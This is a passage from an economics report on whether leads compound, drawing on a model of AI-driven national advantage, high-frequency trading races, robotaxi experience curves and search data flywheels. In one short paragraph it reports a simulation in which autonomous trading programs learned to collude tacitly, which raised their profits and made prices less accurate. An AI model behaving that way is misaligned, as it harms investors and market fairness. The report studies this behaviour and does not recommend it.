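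Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). The paper estimated that AI software was becoming twice as efficient about every six months, and suggested that the doubling time might fall to "a month or two" once AI could do all AI research, which it called "a ballpark figure". Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader after copying, which gives about 0.5. Sytsma cites evidence for the half but none for the quarter, and doubling or halving the quarter would double or halve the result.

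That estimate also doesn't match the term it is used to set. If the leader's software improves faster than the follower's by a constant amount, the technology gap grows by the same amount each year, which is what φ represents. λT instead makes the yearly growth proportional to the gap. Justifying a positive λT requires evidence that a larger lead speeds up the leader's research further, and a one-time jump in research speed isn't enough to show that.

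Sytsma also says there is no empirical precedent for β and ρ, and deliberately draws them from the whole range between 0 and 1. With average values and fast investment, a two-year head start would give the leader about seven times the follower's income before any feedback or erosion, so the three-month runs are a better test of whether a small lead can grow. Of those runs, 39–46% still reached a 100-fold gap, mostly because of the range chosen for λT.

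Recent history gives little support for the idea that a lead in AI widens without limit, though it can't rule that out once AI does the research. The research group Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, and never by more than 14. The lag is also short for models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, though in cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October 2026. These figures measure only technology, and as Sytsma points out, a country can catch up in technology and still fall behind in deployment and hardware.

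### Human bottlenecks and fixed parameters

The main model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits the gains from extra deployment. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and concludes that a decisive advantage is still possible. Extra AI adds less to output while people do much of the work, and the feedback is weaker, but this weakening disappears as AI takes over more of the work.

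This reply depends on how easily AI and people can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above one when two inputs replace each other fairly easily and below one when each needs the other. Suppose AI already supplies ten times as much work as people. With an elasticity of 2, deploying 10% more AI raises total effective labour by about 7%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase is less than 1%, and it keeps shrinking as AI expands. So Sytsma's reply works only if the elasticity is above one, and it doesn't answer the bottleneck argument of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which the tasks that still need people hold back everything else.

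The model also keeps every parameter fixed however large the lead becomes, which can produce absurd results. With plentiful hardware, the flywheel settings would turn a 10% income lead into a 23-fold lead in five years and a roughly 360,000-fold lead in seven. Long before then, the leader would run out of useful things to learn from deployment, or the follower would find much more to copy.

Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. The model's fixed parameters could also understate a lead, because more advanced AI might learn more from each deployment. Sytsma therefore presents the results as a guide to which forces matter, not as a forecast of future incomes.

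The model leaves out trade in goods and services and any alliances the follower might form, both of which could help the follower keep up. It also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend and stay under human control. This assumption favours whichever side deploys AI fastest, because the model includes the gains from moving quickly but not the losses from accidents. If the leader got ahead by supervising its AI less closely, those losses could be large enough to erase its lead.

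## High-frequency trading: what being faster was worth

High-frequency trading firms let software act without human approval long before today's AI agents existed. Their programs trade shares, futures and other assets on electronic exchanges, usually holding them only briefly, and nobody checks an order before it goes out. A firm that required approval could not compete, because a person takes about a fifth of a second to react and the races described here usually end in less than a thousandth of a second. The firms kept competing on speed after removing that human delay, and exchange records show in unusual detail how much the further gains in speed were worth.

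### How the fastest trader gets paid

Market makers are firms that continually offer to both buy and sell an asset. They earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. In return, they provide liquidity, the ability to trade immediately without moving the price much.

Suppose a market maker in New Jersey offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $100.01 each. Futures contracts on the same index, which trade in Chicago, then jump in price, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its outdated offer, while several trading firms that saw the same jump send orders to buy. The exchange processes these messages in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the firm that sent it gets the shares for $40 less than they are worth, and the market maker loses $40.

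The winner earns the same $40 whether it is ahead by a second or a millionth of a second, and the other buyers get nothing, however fast they are. Speed is valuable here only relative to rivals, so if every firm halves its reaction time, the same firm still wins the same $40.

Economists call this trade latency arbitrage, latency being the delay between an event and a response. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the profit to the exchange's rule of processing messages one at a time. Even if all the firms saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, the exchange would process one firm's message first, and that firm would profit. Market makers expect to lose some of these races, so they charge a wider spread, which other investors pay.

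### From fibre to microwaves

The best-documented race was to send prices faster between Chicago's futures market and the share exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. *Information Transmission between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2012) matched price changes in Chicago with the reactions in New Jersey on 558 trading days, and used public licensing records to reconstruct the communication links. The times below are one-way, in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

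| Route | In use from | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older fibre-optic cables | Before August 2010 | 7.25–7.95 | – |
| Spread Networks' straighter cable | August 2010 | 6.65 | $300 million |
| Microwave links | 2011–2012 | 4.2–5.2 | $8 million each |
| Limit set by the speed of light | – | 3.93 | – |

Spread Networks spent its $300 million to save between 0.6 and 1.3 milliseconds, mostly by taking a straighter route than older cables. By March 2011, about seven months later, reactions in New Jersey were getting faster again. Signals travel faster through air than through glass, so a chain of microwave towers beat the new cable by up to 2.5 milliseconds at a small fraction of the price. About 20 organisations had built or were building such links, at a combined cost of around $160 million.

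Laughlin and colleagues put the total cost of the cable and the microwave links, including five years of operation, at more than $500 million, or over $100 million a year. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that one of the main opportunities the firms were racing for, the arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the largest fund tracking the index, was worth about $75 million a year. The links also carried prices for other trades, so the comparison doesn't prove that the firms overspent.

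After that, there was little speed left to gain on this route, because a well-designed microwave link could get within 0.1 milliseconds of the physical limit. Access also became cheaper. The Chicago futures exchange and Nasdaq announced a shared microwave service that, according to WatersTechnology's *Opening Cross*, cost around $20,000 a month. At that price, the $8 million needed to build a link would pay for 33 years of rental. Firms kept competing to reduce the remaining delays, for instance by moving their trading programs from software into specialised chips and renting space beside the exchanges' computers.

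### Faster races for the same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim tested whether faster trading made the opportunities disappear, using exchange data on S&P 500 futures and the fund from 2005 to 2011, accurate to the millisecond. The two prices move almost identically over a minute but hardly move together over a millisecond, and each gap between them is a chance to buy one and sell the other.

The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven milliseconds in 2011. The median profit from each one barely changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility and did not decline as traders got faster. Firms therefore had to react faster to win about the same amount.

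That study covers one pair of assets and infers the races from prices. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill observed races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), because Britain's financial regulator obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages include failed orders, and therefore the traders who lost the races. The study counted a race whenever at least two participants went for the same share at the same price within a window of at most half a millisecond, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

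The average share in the FTSE 100, Britain's index of its 100 largest listed companies, had 537 such races a day, about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, there would have been only one to four races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the exchange's equipment processed the messages out of order, and the firm that had arrived second won. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume.

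An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races together cost other investors about 0.005% of what they traded, or £5 per £100,000. The effective spread was only about 0.03%, so ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. Extrapolating to all the world's stock markets gives a cost of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. The global figure is much less certain than the London ones because it assumes that races account for a similar share of trading elsewhere.

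The same six firms won 82% of the races, and in most races the loser was also one of the six. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%, while the second most successful won 18% and lost 27%. The group was ahead of everyone else, but no firm in it was far enough ahead of the others to win consistently.

### Did the leaders pull away?

Nine weeks of data can't show whether a lead grows. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms from 2010 to 2014, using a Swedish regulator's records of every trade in 25 large Swedish companies. They measured how quickly each firm could follow one trade with another, ranked the firms by that speed each month, and compared their trading revenue.

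Firms outside the five fastest earned an average of about 10,900 kronor a day in these shares. Those in the top five earned about 26,300, and the fastest firm earned about 51,000, nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. Once the comparison included speed rank, a firm's absolute speed no longer had a clear effect. The fastest firms made more money because they won more trades, and they didn't earn reliably more per krona traded.

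Fast firms might earn more because they are better run, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling a faster connection. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Those that moved up improved their revenue and trading volume relative to the others. Seven firms are too few to settle the question, but the result supports the view that rank itself was worth money.

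Over the five years, the fastest firm's lead nearly vanished. In 2010 the fastest firm could react in about 62 microseconds, while the top five as a group needed more than 1,280. By 2014 the fastest firm took about ten microseconds, and the rest of the top five had almost caught up. The average across all the firms mostly reflects the slower ones, and it stayed at around 25,000 microseconds, so many firms probably weren't trying to be first.

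Revenue stayed concentrated even as the leading firms' speeds converged. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, so three equal firms would score 0.33 and four would score 0.25. The index for trading revenue stayed between 0.275 and 0.354 with no significant trend, while the index for trading volume fell slightly. New firms tended to be slower, earn less and leave sooner. Individual firms' success also lasted. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next.

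The leading firms kept their advantage, but it did not compound. A compounding lead would have made revenue more concentrated each year, as the leading firm used one year's profits to win a larger share of the next year's races. In the earlier equation for the lead, speed had a weak feedback rate. Profits could pay for better equipment, but each further microsecond cost more to save, the speed of light limited how far delays could fall, and a rival could buy much of the same equipment. Experience, secret trading methods and contracts that stop employees from taking those methods to a competitor seem to have kept newcomers out. Those barriers can protect a group of firms for years without making any of them grow faster.

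### How much of the gain went on speed

In a simple version of the Budish, Cramton and Shim model, trading firms can end up spending as much on speed as they earn from it. Suppose latency arbitrage is worth $100 million a year and ten equally fast firms share it. Each expects to earn $10 million a year, so each will pay up to that much to stay as fast as the others. If they all spend that much, the whole $100 million goes to cables, chips and engineers. A firm that stopped spending would be no better off, because it would save $10 million a year but lose the same amount in arbitrage income.

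Actual firms kept more than the model predicts. Baron and colleagues collected the accounts of five large trading firms, whose profits were 27% to 65% of trading revenue after depreciation. At the three firms they compared for 2014, fixed costs such as technology and data lines were 18% to 27% of revenue. But these are successful firms, so the figures leave out whatever unsuccessful ones spent before they gave up.

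One analyst cited by Laughlin and colleagues estimated that US high-frequency trading revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012. The number of shares traded roughly halved over the same period, which would explain part of the fall and implies that revenue per share traded also roughly halved. Swedish revenue didn't fall like this, so competition doesn't always reduce what firms earn from being faster. But as firms spent more on speed, any one firm's time advantage reliably disappeared, and it had to keep spending just to hold its rank.

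A trading firm can still pull ahead of its rivals, though probably for reasons other than speed. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Jane Street, a New York trading firm, had net trading revenue of $20.5 billion in 2024, about twice its 2023 total. Citadel Securities, one of its largest rivals, had $9.7 billion, up by about 55%. Jane Street's lead over Citadel Securities widened from roughly 1.7 times to 2.1 times in a year. But Jane Street earns much of its money by pricing funds, bonds and options that are hard to value and by holding them for longer, so its growth is weak evidence of what a microsecond is worth. One year is also too short to show that the lead was compounding.

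### Whether fast traders help other investors

Defenders of high-frequency trading usually argue that it makes prices more accurate and trading cheaper. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) summarises evidence on both sides. In a 2014 study by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, high-frequency firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which brings prices closer to what assets are worth. Fast traders can also link buyers and sellers who arrive at different times. The cost of trading fell substantially as markets became electronic, although Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

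Critics of the speed race mostly accept that automation helped, but they doubt the value of the last few microseconds. Prices that adjust in seven milliseconds are hardly more useful to a pension fund than prices that adjust in eight, and market makers still have to charge for the risk of being slower than other traders.

*Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) examines what happened to trading costs when bad weather took away some firms' speed advantage. Heavy rain or snow between Chicago and New York disrupts microwave links, so the firms with access to them have to fall back on the slower cable. In 2011 and 2012 only a few firms had such access, and a storm removed their advantage for about 50 minutes at a time. During these storms, trading costs in funds linked to the futures market fell by up to 5.2%, according to the version of the study published in 2020. In the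 winter of 2012–13, one microwave provider began selling the latest prices to anyone who subscribed, and costs fell again, this time permanently.

Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, answered that the second result supports the industry, since the market improved once fast links were widely available. That reading is fair and fits the view that the harm comes from unequal speed. Both the storms, which slowed the fastest firms, and the subscription service, which sped up everyone else, narrowed the speed gap and made trading cheaper.

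### Rules that remove the value of being first

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and carry out the trades at a single price that balances supply and demand. A firm that is five microseconds faster would then benefit only if news arrived in the last five microseconds before an auction, which is 0.005% of the time. Otherwise, all the firms would get their orders in. Firms trying to buy at an outdated price would also have to outbid one another, so most of the $40 in the earlier example would go to the seller.

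In a letter to the US futures regulator, they added that batching could make sudden crashes less likely, partly because market makers would offer more at each price and computers would have time to process the orders. The 17% saving in London was calculated from the cost of the races, and no exchange has tested it by switching to batches. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years, most recently every five seconds, but replaced them with continuous trading in March 2020.

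Exchanges have more often tried speed bumps, which are deliberate delays. IEX, a US exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. A delay that applies equally to everyone doesn't change who arrives first, but in the meantime IEX can update the prices of some orders already on its book, which protects them from faster traders. Other speed bumps delay only orders that would accept an existing offer, which gives the market maker time to cancel that offer. The objection is that market makers can also cancel when they see a genuine investor buying elsewhere, which makes displayed prices less dependable.

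Evidence on this second kind is mixed. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying such orders by one to three milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha earned more but that liquidity across the Canadian market got worse. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada paper, found no evidence of an effect on trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate. In 2020 the US securities regulator rejected a similar four-millisecond delay at another exchange, Cboe EDGA.

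These rules matter for durable dominance because they show how fragile an advantage can be when it depends on being faster than rivals. A trading firm may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on being first, and an exchange or a regulator could remove most of the value by changing how messages are sorted. The firms know this, and Aquilina and colleagues point out that the profits give them a strong incentive to defend the existing rules.

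### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

High-frequency trading is a good guide to what happens when AI agents compete for the same limited opportunity. Two companies' agents might bid for one advertising slot or try to buy the same underpriced goods, and speed in combat is partly similar. In these cases, an organisation that keeps a person in the loop loses nearly every time, so its rivals' autonomy premium is large at first. Once everyone has removed the person, looser supervision is necessary to compete but is no longer an advantage. The premium then goes to whoever is fastest, and the others must still pay for the technology.

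Most work for AI agents differs from high-frequency trading, where reacting faster doesn't create more outdated offers to trade against, because the total gain isn't fixed. A software firm that finishes a project in half the time can start another, and its customers benefit even if a rival is faster still. In software, research and most services, speed is therefore valuable even to a firm that isn't the fastest, and one firm's gain need not be another's loss. A premium is more likely to last there than in trading, and rivals have less reason to match every improvement whatever the expense.

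The trading evidence is weakest as a guide to cases where one advantage helps produce the next. Winning a race helps a trading firm win later ones only through what the money can buy. An AI company's research agents may help build better research agents, and that loop has no known limit as definite as the speed of light is for trading.

AI is also changing trading in ways that have little to do with speed. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji put trading programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not communicate, yet they often settled into trading less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits and made prices less accurate. If real markets behaved like this, a group of firms with autonomous traders could keep high profits without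 any of them being ahead of the others.

Removing human checks also exposed trading firms to rare but very large losses. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, then one of the largest US market makers, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. A firm that earns about £2 per race won would have to win well over 100 million races to earn that back. Outside investors rescued Knight within days, and GETCO, a rival high-frequency firm, merged with it the following year.

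## Driverless vehicles: what more miles buy

Driverless taxis could have a stronger flywheel than high-frequency trading, because each trip earns money and also records how the software handled the road.

Driverless miles are those a car drives with nobody ready to take the wheel, although staff may advise it remotely. On supervised miles, a person in the car has to step in when the software makes a mistake. Companies sometimes add the two together in announcements, but only driverless miles show that the software can drive without that person.

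### The experience curve

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build a plane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar experience curves in many industries, with different percentages. For a driverless fleet with a 20% learning rate, the curve would be:

failure rate = constant × (total miles)^(−0.32)

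The exponent is −0.32 because 2 to that power is 0.8.

Suppose the leader has driven 200 million miles and the follower 100 million. The follower is one doubling behind, so its failure rate is 25% higher (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If each then drives 100 million miles a year, after one year the leader's total is 1.5 times the follower's, and the follower's failure rate is 14% higher. After five years, the leader's total is 1.17 times the follower's, and the follower's failure rate is 5% higher. The leader is still 100 million miles ahead, but those miles matter less as both totals grow.

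If the leader keeps driving twice as many new miles as the follower, the follower's failure rate stays 25% higher than the leader's. The gap widens only if the leader drives more than two thirds of new miles. With three quarters of them, the gap would eventually level off at 42%, and even with 90%, the follower's failure rate would level off at about double the leader's.

### Who drives without a driver

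Alphabet's Waymo has the longest published record. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the current pace at about 50 million miles a quarter. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars in Waymo's ten largest markets. In California, Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

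Tesla started later. It reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles in July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The total was close to two million by the end of that month, according to the Tencent News report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (Su Yang 苏扬, 2026). On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the figure may include supervised ones. If all ten million were driverless, Tesla's weekly mileage must have grown by more than 20% a week since September. That is possible for a young fleet, which one crowd-sourced count puts at more than 1,300 cars.

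Baidu is the largest operator in China. In November 2025 it reported about 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles) and 17 million rides in total, including 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter. It operated in 22 cities, with safety staff in some of them. Baidu said that an airbag had gone off about once every ten million kilometres, but it did not publish the detailed crash records needed for a fair comparison with Waymo. Pony.ai, WeRide and Amazon's Zoox run smaller driverless services.

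Independent comparisons are scarce for the same reason. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage figures for the others. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same places.

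### Whether Waymo got safer with experience

Waymo's own figures go back further and allow a test of the experience curve. The first row below comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and the others come from two versions of the company's safety page. Each row covers all driverless miles up to that date, and the human benchmark is adjusted for the places where Waymo drives.

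| Total driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (October 2023) | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| 170.7 million (December 2025) | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Total mileage grew 38-fold, or a little over five doublings. With a 20% learning rate, the crash rate should have fallen by about 70%. It didn't fall, either in absolute terms or relative to human drivers. The first row is based on only about three crashes, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a later version of that study put the reduction at 80%. But even if the true rate in 2023 was twice as high as the table shows, the fall since then would be much smaller than the learning curve predicts.

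Progress in the first half of 2026 was also unclear. Subtracting the totals on Waymo's earlier page from the later ones gives roughly 60 injury crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.60 per million, down from the earlier average of 0.71. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31 per million. Chance could explain both changes. The rate of minor collisions is more encouraging. California's regulator counts any contact, however slight, and Hubbard calculates 6.0 per million miles for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in seven quarters.

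The most likely explanation is that Waymo used its experience to expand from a few areas into busier streets and more cities while staying about 80% below the human rate. A company that had stayed on the same quiet streets might have followed the experience curve more closely, but its business would have been much smaller.

Some of the remaining crashes may also be beyond the software's control. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and a careful driver can't do much about being hit from behind. These collisions are 48% less common than in the human benchmark. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% less common, which leaves little room to improve. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, found the same 96% reduction after 56.7 million miles.

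Passengers would hardly notice a safety lead of the size the experience curve predicts. At its current crash rate and average trip length, Waymo has about one injury crash per 350,000 trips. A rival with a 25% higher rate would have one per 280,000. Regulators and insurers might act on that difference, but most riders will choose by price, waiting time and where the cars go. This weakens the step of the flywheel in which better software wins a larger share of new miles.

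Driverless cars also still need some human help, and experience has not yet reduced that need. In California, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 1,760 times a day. That was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, but for now the amount of remote help grows with the fleet.

### Which miles teach

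Most driving is uneventful, and software that already handles it improves little with another mile. The events that matter most are extremely rare. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a crash with a serious injury about once every five million miles, and Waymo has had only about three in its whole record. Developers can't wait for crashes to learn from, so they search their recordings for near misses and odd situations and recreate them in simulation. They can turn one unusual minute on the road into thousands of simulated tests by changing the details, for instance by making a pedestrian step out half a second earlier.

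In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how more data and compute affect one part of Waymo's software. Their models use five seconds of traffic data to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move over the next 11 seconds. Across 84 models of different sizes, prediction errors fell as a power law in compute, meaning that each tenfold increase cut them by a similar percentage. Failures in simulated driving also fell. The best use of ten times the compute was a model about four times as large, trained on almost three times as many examples.

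The gains shrank as the models grew, and performance seemed to approach a limit. Baniodeh and colleagues can't tell whether this is because some human behaviour is unpredictable or because of limitations in their data. If human unpredictability is the cause, a company far ahead in data would gain less and less from adding more.

The training set was also surprisingly small, at 5.6 million miles, all driven by people. Waymo's driverless fleet now covers that distance in about ten days, and a well-funded competitor could collect as much data with hired drivers. The study found that driving models need much more data for their size than language models do, so larger training sets would probably help. The choice of data matters too. Baniodeh and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which adding more examples of rare situations to the training data brought significant gains.

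They also trained a model only on the recorded movements of surrounding road users. It learned to predict the recording car's own path, and ten miles of watching were as useful as two to three miles of direct demonstration. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so video from elsewhere may be less useful. Still, the result suggests that a company that is behind can learn from traffic it doesn't control, including its rivals' cars.

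### Tesla's billions of supervised miles

Tesla trails Waymo in driverless operation despite having far more total miles. Its customers had driven more than six billion miles with its supervised Full Self-Driving software by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Waymo then had about 127 million driverless miles, so Tesla's total was 47 times as large. On a 20% experience curve that counted every mile equally, Tesla's failure rate would have been about 70% lower than Waymo's. Yet nine months later, Tesla had driven only 380,000 robotaxi miles without a supervisor. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the following year.

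One reason is that when a driver takes over, the recording shows that something worried them but not whether the software would have recovered. Drivers may also avoid using the software in the places where it would learn most. But comparing Waymo with Tesla can't isolate the value of supervised miles, because Waymo's cars also use laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras.

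Tesla's defenders can point to its rapid growth since it removed supervisors. Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles. Tesla may have reached ten million about a year and a half after its first robotaxi rides, depending on what its announcement counts. Its supervised miles may have prepared the software for this growth, but Tesla also started with much better AI methods and cheaper computing than Waymo had in the 2010s.

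Tesla's safety record is still too short to show whether its driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In July it claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 miles, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). At the human crash rate Waymo uses for Austin, an average driver would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and about a 30% chance of having none. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, then had eight crashes in its first two months of service. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (Webtekno) describes four driverless crashes at no more than about five miles an hour and two high-speed injury crashes with a test driver aboard.

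The supervised software doesn't show a clear experience curve either. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, finds in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes have risen faster than miles. City driving, which is harder than motorway driving, grew from 36% to 42% of those miles in about a year, so this may be another case of software improving while its work gets harder.

### Learning that leaks and learning that fades

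The simple experience curve assumes that a company learns only from its own output. In 1994 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested this on memory chips. They found learning rates averaging 20%, and estimated that a manufacturer learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself. Manufacturers learned as much from foreign firms as from other firms in their own country.

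With the same leakage, the follower in the earlier example would have a failure rate 11% higher than the leader's, instead of 25% higher. Its own 100 million miles plus a third of the leader's 200 million would give it the equivalent of 167 million miles. The leader would have the equivalent of 233 million, because it learns from the follower too. Nobody has measured the rate of leakage between driverless car companies. Engineers change employers, suppliers sell similar sensors and chips to several customers, and Waymo publishes research and a large set of driving data. But Waymo keeps its detailed records of rare events private, and those may be the most valuable.

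Experience can also disappear. In 2000 the economist C. Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed, while producing its L-1011 airliner, lost almost 40% of its accumulated experience each year as workers left or moved to other jobs. At that rate, only about 8% of the experience gained five years ago would remain, and a company's current output would matter far more than its total output to date.

Software should lose much less of what it learns than a workforce does, because the recordings remain. Those recordings can still go out of date when roads, traffic or sensors change. Waymo is replacing some of its older cars with the Ojai, a van with newer sensors that opened to all riders in three cities in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Some of what the company learned on its previous cars will carry over, but it has to check the software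 again in the new vehicle.

### Permits, cars and the end of Cruise

A robotaxi company can't use better software to drive more miles until a regulator permits it. California allowed Waymo to expand to 18 counties in August 2026. Two months later, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Permit requirements can also protect a leading company that already has a long safety record. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

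Setbacks can reverse years of progress. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level. One accident started the collapse of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In autumn 2023 Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles, compared with Waymo's seven million. On a 20% experience curve, that gap would have made Cruise's failure rate only about 12% higher than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's actual crash rate in San Francisco was also higher than Waymo's.

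On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo's lead over Cruise, its closest American rival, became enormous because Cruise left the market, with little contribution from the experience curve.

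The number of cars and passengers also limits growth. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while rides fell 3%, and 47.9% of its miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was preparing new areas. An empty car can collect the same driving data as a full one, but it earns no fares to help pay for more cars.

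Tesla's position is nearly the reverse. Its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, so about 11 days of full production would match Waymo's fleet in the ten largest markets. Before it can use that capacity, Tesla has to show that the cars are safe without a supervisor and satisfy the federal road safety regulator, which has made 21 requests about how the company certified the Cybercab. If it succeeds, 10,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day would pass Waymo's June 2026 total mileage in about nine months.

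## Search engines and software agents: data from users and network effects

Waymo's extra miles helped it expand to more cities but did not clearly lower its crash rate. Web search should be a better setting for a data flywheel, because a search engine records billions of searches and an improvement reaches every user at once, without the need to build cars or obtain permits. Google also has a very large lead, with about 90% of searches worldwide, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026).

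### How the loop works and where it can break

Suppose many people who search for "jaguar repair" skip the first result and click the third. The search engine moves the third result up, later searchers find a garage faster, and some of them come back more often or switch from a rival. For this loop to work, use has to produce informative data, the data has to improve the product, and users have to notice the improvement and switch.

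The strength of the loop depends on all three steps. Suppose a firm has 10% more users than its rival and therefore 10% more data. If that data makes its product 1% better, and a 1% better product attracts 2% more users, the firm's lead grows from 10% to 12%. The extra 2% then adds another 0.4%, and so on, until the lead levels off at 12.5%. This is a level effect, because each trip around the loop adds only a fifth as much as the one before. For the lead to compound, the 1% improvement would have to attract at least 10% more users.

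Any step can fail. A search engine gains no useful information when the millionth person types "facebook.com" and clicks the top link. A product may already be almost as good as data can make it. Users may not notice an improvement, or may never try the product because their browser defaults to another one.

### Why data helps most at the start

The economists Farboodi and Veldkamp (2022), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, work out what happens when a firm uses data to make better predictions. Each firm in their model has to choose a production technique, such as which colour of car to make. The best choice drifts over time, and every sale gives the firm another noisy clue about it. In the simplest version:

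expected quality = maximum quality − 1/Ω − unpredictable error

Ω (omega) is the firm's stock of knowledge, measured by how precise its forecast is. Raising Ω from 1 to 2 reduces the forecast error, 1/Ω, from 1 to 0.5. Raising it from 10 to 11 takes the same amount of new data but reduces the error by only 0.009, about 1/55 as much. More data cannot remove the unpredictable error.

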